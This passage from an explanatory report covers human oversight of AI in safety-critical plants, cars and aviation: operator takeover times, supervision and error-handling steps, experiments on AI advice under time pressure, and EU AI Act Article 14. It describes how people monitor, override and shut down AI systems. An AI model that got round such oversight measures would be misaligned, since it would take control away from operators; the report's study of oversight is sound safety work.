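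The operator may therefore have to take over a task that was too difficult for ordinary software. Adelard says that operators should be able to perform the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This requirement is sensible when the AI reads a trend or identifies a leak, but nobody could take over from an AI that continuously balances forty valves. The operator of such a system can only shut it down, so designers should calculate how long she needs to do that and make sure that a shutdown is safe.

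Adelard also warns that a person in the loop can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for AI errors that she could not easily have identified. The three regulators want developers to decide how the operator or the AI will recognise that a person is needed, how control will pass to that person, and when it may return to the AI. This last decision may be harder for an AI than for a conventional controller, which can go back into service once a technician has replaced its faulty sensor. An operator may have no comparable evidence that an AI will behave properly again.

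The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, proposes a more specific condition for the handover in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. The time for a safe transition includes the time people need to recover from reduced vigilance, decide and act. Developers would have to show in realistic tests that representative users, even when distracted, can detect an AI's shortcomings and take over in the time available. This is stricter than Regulation 157's check that a driver is looking at the road, because it tests whether the person can take over in time.

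### Supervising an AI component

The amount of human supervision an AI needs, and the amount that is possible, depend mainly on three factors in Adelard's report:

- Criticality. Supervision should be proportionate to the risk from a failure, and for some highly critical functions AI is probably not an option at all.
- Autonomy. The more an AI does independently, the harder it is for people to detect and control its failures. They may be limited to reviewing logs and trends, so designers may have to reduce the AI's autonomy.
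- The interface. It determines whether the operator can question an output or has to infer the AI's state from indirect signs. Procedures and logs count as part of it.

An AI that makes critical decisions several times a second most needs supervision, but its supervisor can do the least about any single decision. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic approach in nuclear operations, but notes that it may not suit systems that have to decide rapidly. Even where approval is suitable, it is a weak safeguard if people give it without checking, as Manzey's students did.

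Adelard also breaks the handling of an AI error into activities. Suppose an AI in the invented plant estimates that the storage tank will last three hours, when it will actually last 20 minutes.

| Activity | In the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Problem detection | The operator thinks that three hours seems too long. |
| Problem indication | She mentions her concern to the shift manager. |
| Error detection | She compares two tank readings taken 5 minutes apart and finds that the estimate is wrong. |
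| Error indication | She reports the error to the engineer responsible for the AI. |
| Error explanation and investigation | The engineer discovers that the training data contained no leaks of this size. |
| Error control | The crew stops using the estimate and works from the tank level. |
| Error correction | The developers retrain the model and test it again. |

When a conventional instrument fails, the failure is often obvious, for example because the reading drops to zero. With an AI, the operator may have only a vague suspicion of a problem, without having established that there is an error. Adelard wants her to be able to act on that suspicion even if an investigation later finds nothing wrong. But checking takes time, and if she spends 3 minutes on each of four AI outputs in an emergency, she has used 12 minutes even if all four are correct.

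Adelard gives no durations for these activities. Some would take too long for any emergency, since finding a gap in training data may take weeks. The list also puts explanation and investigation before control. That order is reasonable for a slow fault in a maintenance program, but the operator with 20 minutes of water has to stop relying on the estimate first and leave others to explain it. To do that, she needs the raw tank level on her display, because otherwise she has nothing to compare with the AI's summary.

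### When AI helps with diagnosis

AI might save an operator time by filtering an alarm flood or suggesting its cause. Bye mentions both possibilities, including the use of large language models. Recent experiments somewhat support this idea, though most participants were students or medical staff.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23. One group worked with the basic system, another had fewer unimportant alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and the last had all of this plus AI decision support. In one scenario, the nitrogen supply that maintains pressure in a tank failed, and participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly. AI support was associated with faster and more accurate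 responses.

The study measured accuracy by how close a participant's setting came to the middle of the procedure's specified range, so it reflected how well people carried out the response rather than whether they understood the fault. The scenario also had no alarm flood. The results are therefore encouraging evidence for AI guidance on a known fault, but much weaker evidence for its use in diagnosing a puzzling one.

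The recent research with emergency experts comes from medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners 12 simulated cases of injured children. Under a time limit, participants decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's information in others, and a summary with a recommendation in the rest. The experimenters simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

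Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without support, while the summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. The difference between the two forms of support was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. Neither form of support made participants slower.

The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion and could check it against the recommendation. In a real emergency, nobody knows when the last important fact will arrive, so the system may give its recommendation before it has enough information or after the operator has already decided.

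AI support can also slow people down. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, consultations took an average of 364 seconds with the AI and 329 without it, an increase of 10.7%. Diagnoses improved on the study's main measure, but the doctor's first choice was not correct significantly more often (56% of consultations with the AI, 51% without it). An extra half minute matters little in a primary care consultation, but it would have been most of the time the crew of flight 447 had to prevent the stall.

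### When the advice is wrong

Wrong AI advice can lower people's accuracy more than correct advice raises it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews a large randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, AI would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20 to 28% of its advice were biased in this way. Explanations hardly helped, since biased AI with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points from the baseline.

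Average accuracy can hide this harm. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students judged pictures of eardrums, and their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with AI advice. The advice was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three. Participants had already done worse on those three without the AI, probably because the pictures were harder, but the gap between them and the other 18 widened once participants saw the advice. Because the advice was wrong for only three of the 21 pictures, a loss on those three has little effect on overall accuracy.

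None of these doctors was dealing with an emergency. Stein describes older simulator research in which some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask operators how they would treat an AI's advice.

Time pressure probably makes wrong advice harder to reject. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people saw the advice only after making an initial decision, and they were more willing to accept it when they had more time. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to what they had seen or thought first. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people answered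 faster when they got advice before making an initial decision than when they got it afterwards, with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments used experts in the task, but the pattern fits the tendency of stressed people to stop looking too early.

A wrong suggestion also delays the crew, even if they eventually reject it. Suppose the median crew facing the leaking pipe needs 20 minutes and has 45 available, with the same spread as in the earlier calculations, so that about 2% of crews are late. If an AI then suggests the cause, the median falls to 15 minutes when the suggestion is right, but rises to 40 when the AI wrongly identifies the cleaners' hose, because the crew first has to discover the error. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, the average response becomes 12.5% shorter, but the share of late crews doubles to about 4%, an increase that would be missed by measuring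 only the average time.

In this example, the AI would have to be right about 95% of the time just to keep the number of late crews unchanged. Bye remarks that AI engineers may talk about systems that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. An AI that only gives advice does not need to be that reliable if the crew can check its suggestions. But its success rate on everyday questions is weak evidence of how reliable it will be in an accident, when the inputs are least like its training data and operators have the least experience to draw on in judging its answers.

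### Keeping advice from replacing diagnosis

Telling operators to check every suggestion is unlikely to work. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), pilots said in interviews that they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also objected to reviewing every recommendation. Their objection is reasonable, because an adviser whose every answer needs a full check may save no time. The same paper reports that people's over-reliance on an AI grew with repeated use, even when they used it only briefly over a longer period. A short trial before installation could therefore overstate how critical operators will be a year later.

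A second crew member is not a dependable safeguard either. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result. Training also helped, especially when trainees experienced automation failures instead of only hearing that they were possible.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them active. Bainbridge's objection to deliberate failures also applies here, and during an emergency, deliberately bad advice could use up the crew's entire time margin. The idea makes more sense in a simulator, where crews could practise rejecting a convincing but wrong diagnosis without risk to the plant.

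A less intrusive design for the operator with the leak would have the AI suggest a cause and a reading that could disprove it. "Possible hose leak: the tank level should be steady" takes a few seconds to check and would direct her to the relevant display. This would not help when no such reading exists, and it would need testing with real crews.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

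- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article sets no time equivalent to the 30 minutes in a reactor control room or the 10 seconds in an automated car, and it does not require a provider to measure how long people take to understand a failure. A provider could argue that oversight is not effective if people cannot respond in time, and a regulator could demand evidence on this point, but the Act leaves them to set the figure. The requirement for a safe halt may help an operator in an emergency more than the requirement for understanding, because she can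 press a stop button before she has diagnosed the fault.

Bye asks when human oversight can count as fulfilled, and whether it is possible "without human insight". Article 14 does not settle this for an opaque model. It requires an understanding of the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which is less than understanding why it produced a particular output. Adelard attributes three levels of oversight to the Act, in which a person commands the AI, approves its decisions or supervises it. These levels come from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, not from Article 14, so a company cannot comply simply by choosing one.

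The requirement does not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the electricity supply, which would probably include some AI in nuclear power stations. The later date is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and airliners, which have their own approval rules. The Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when it adds to those rules, so any minimum time for a driver or pilot to take over from an AI would have to come from those rules.
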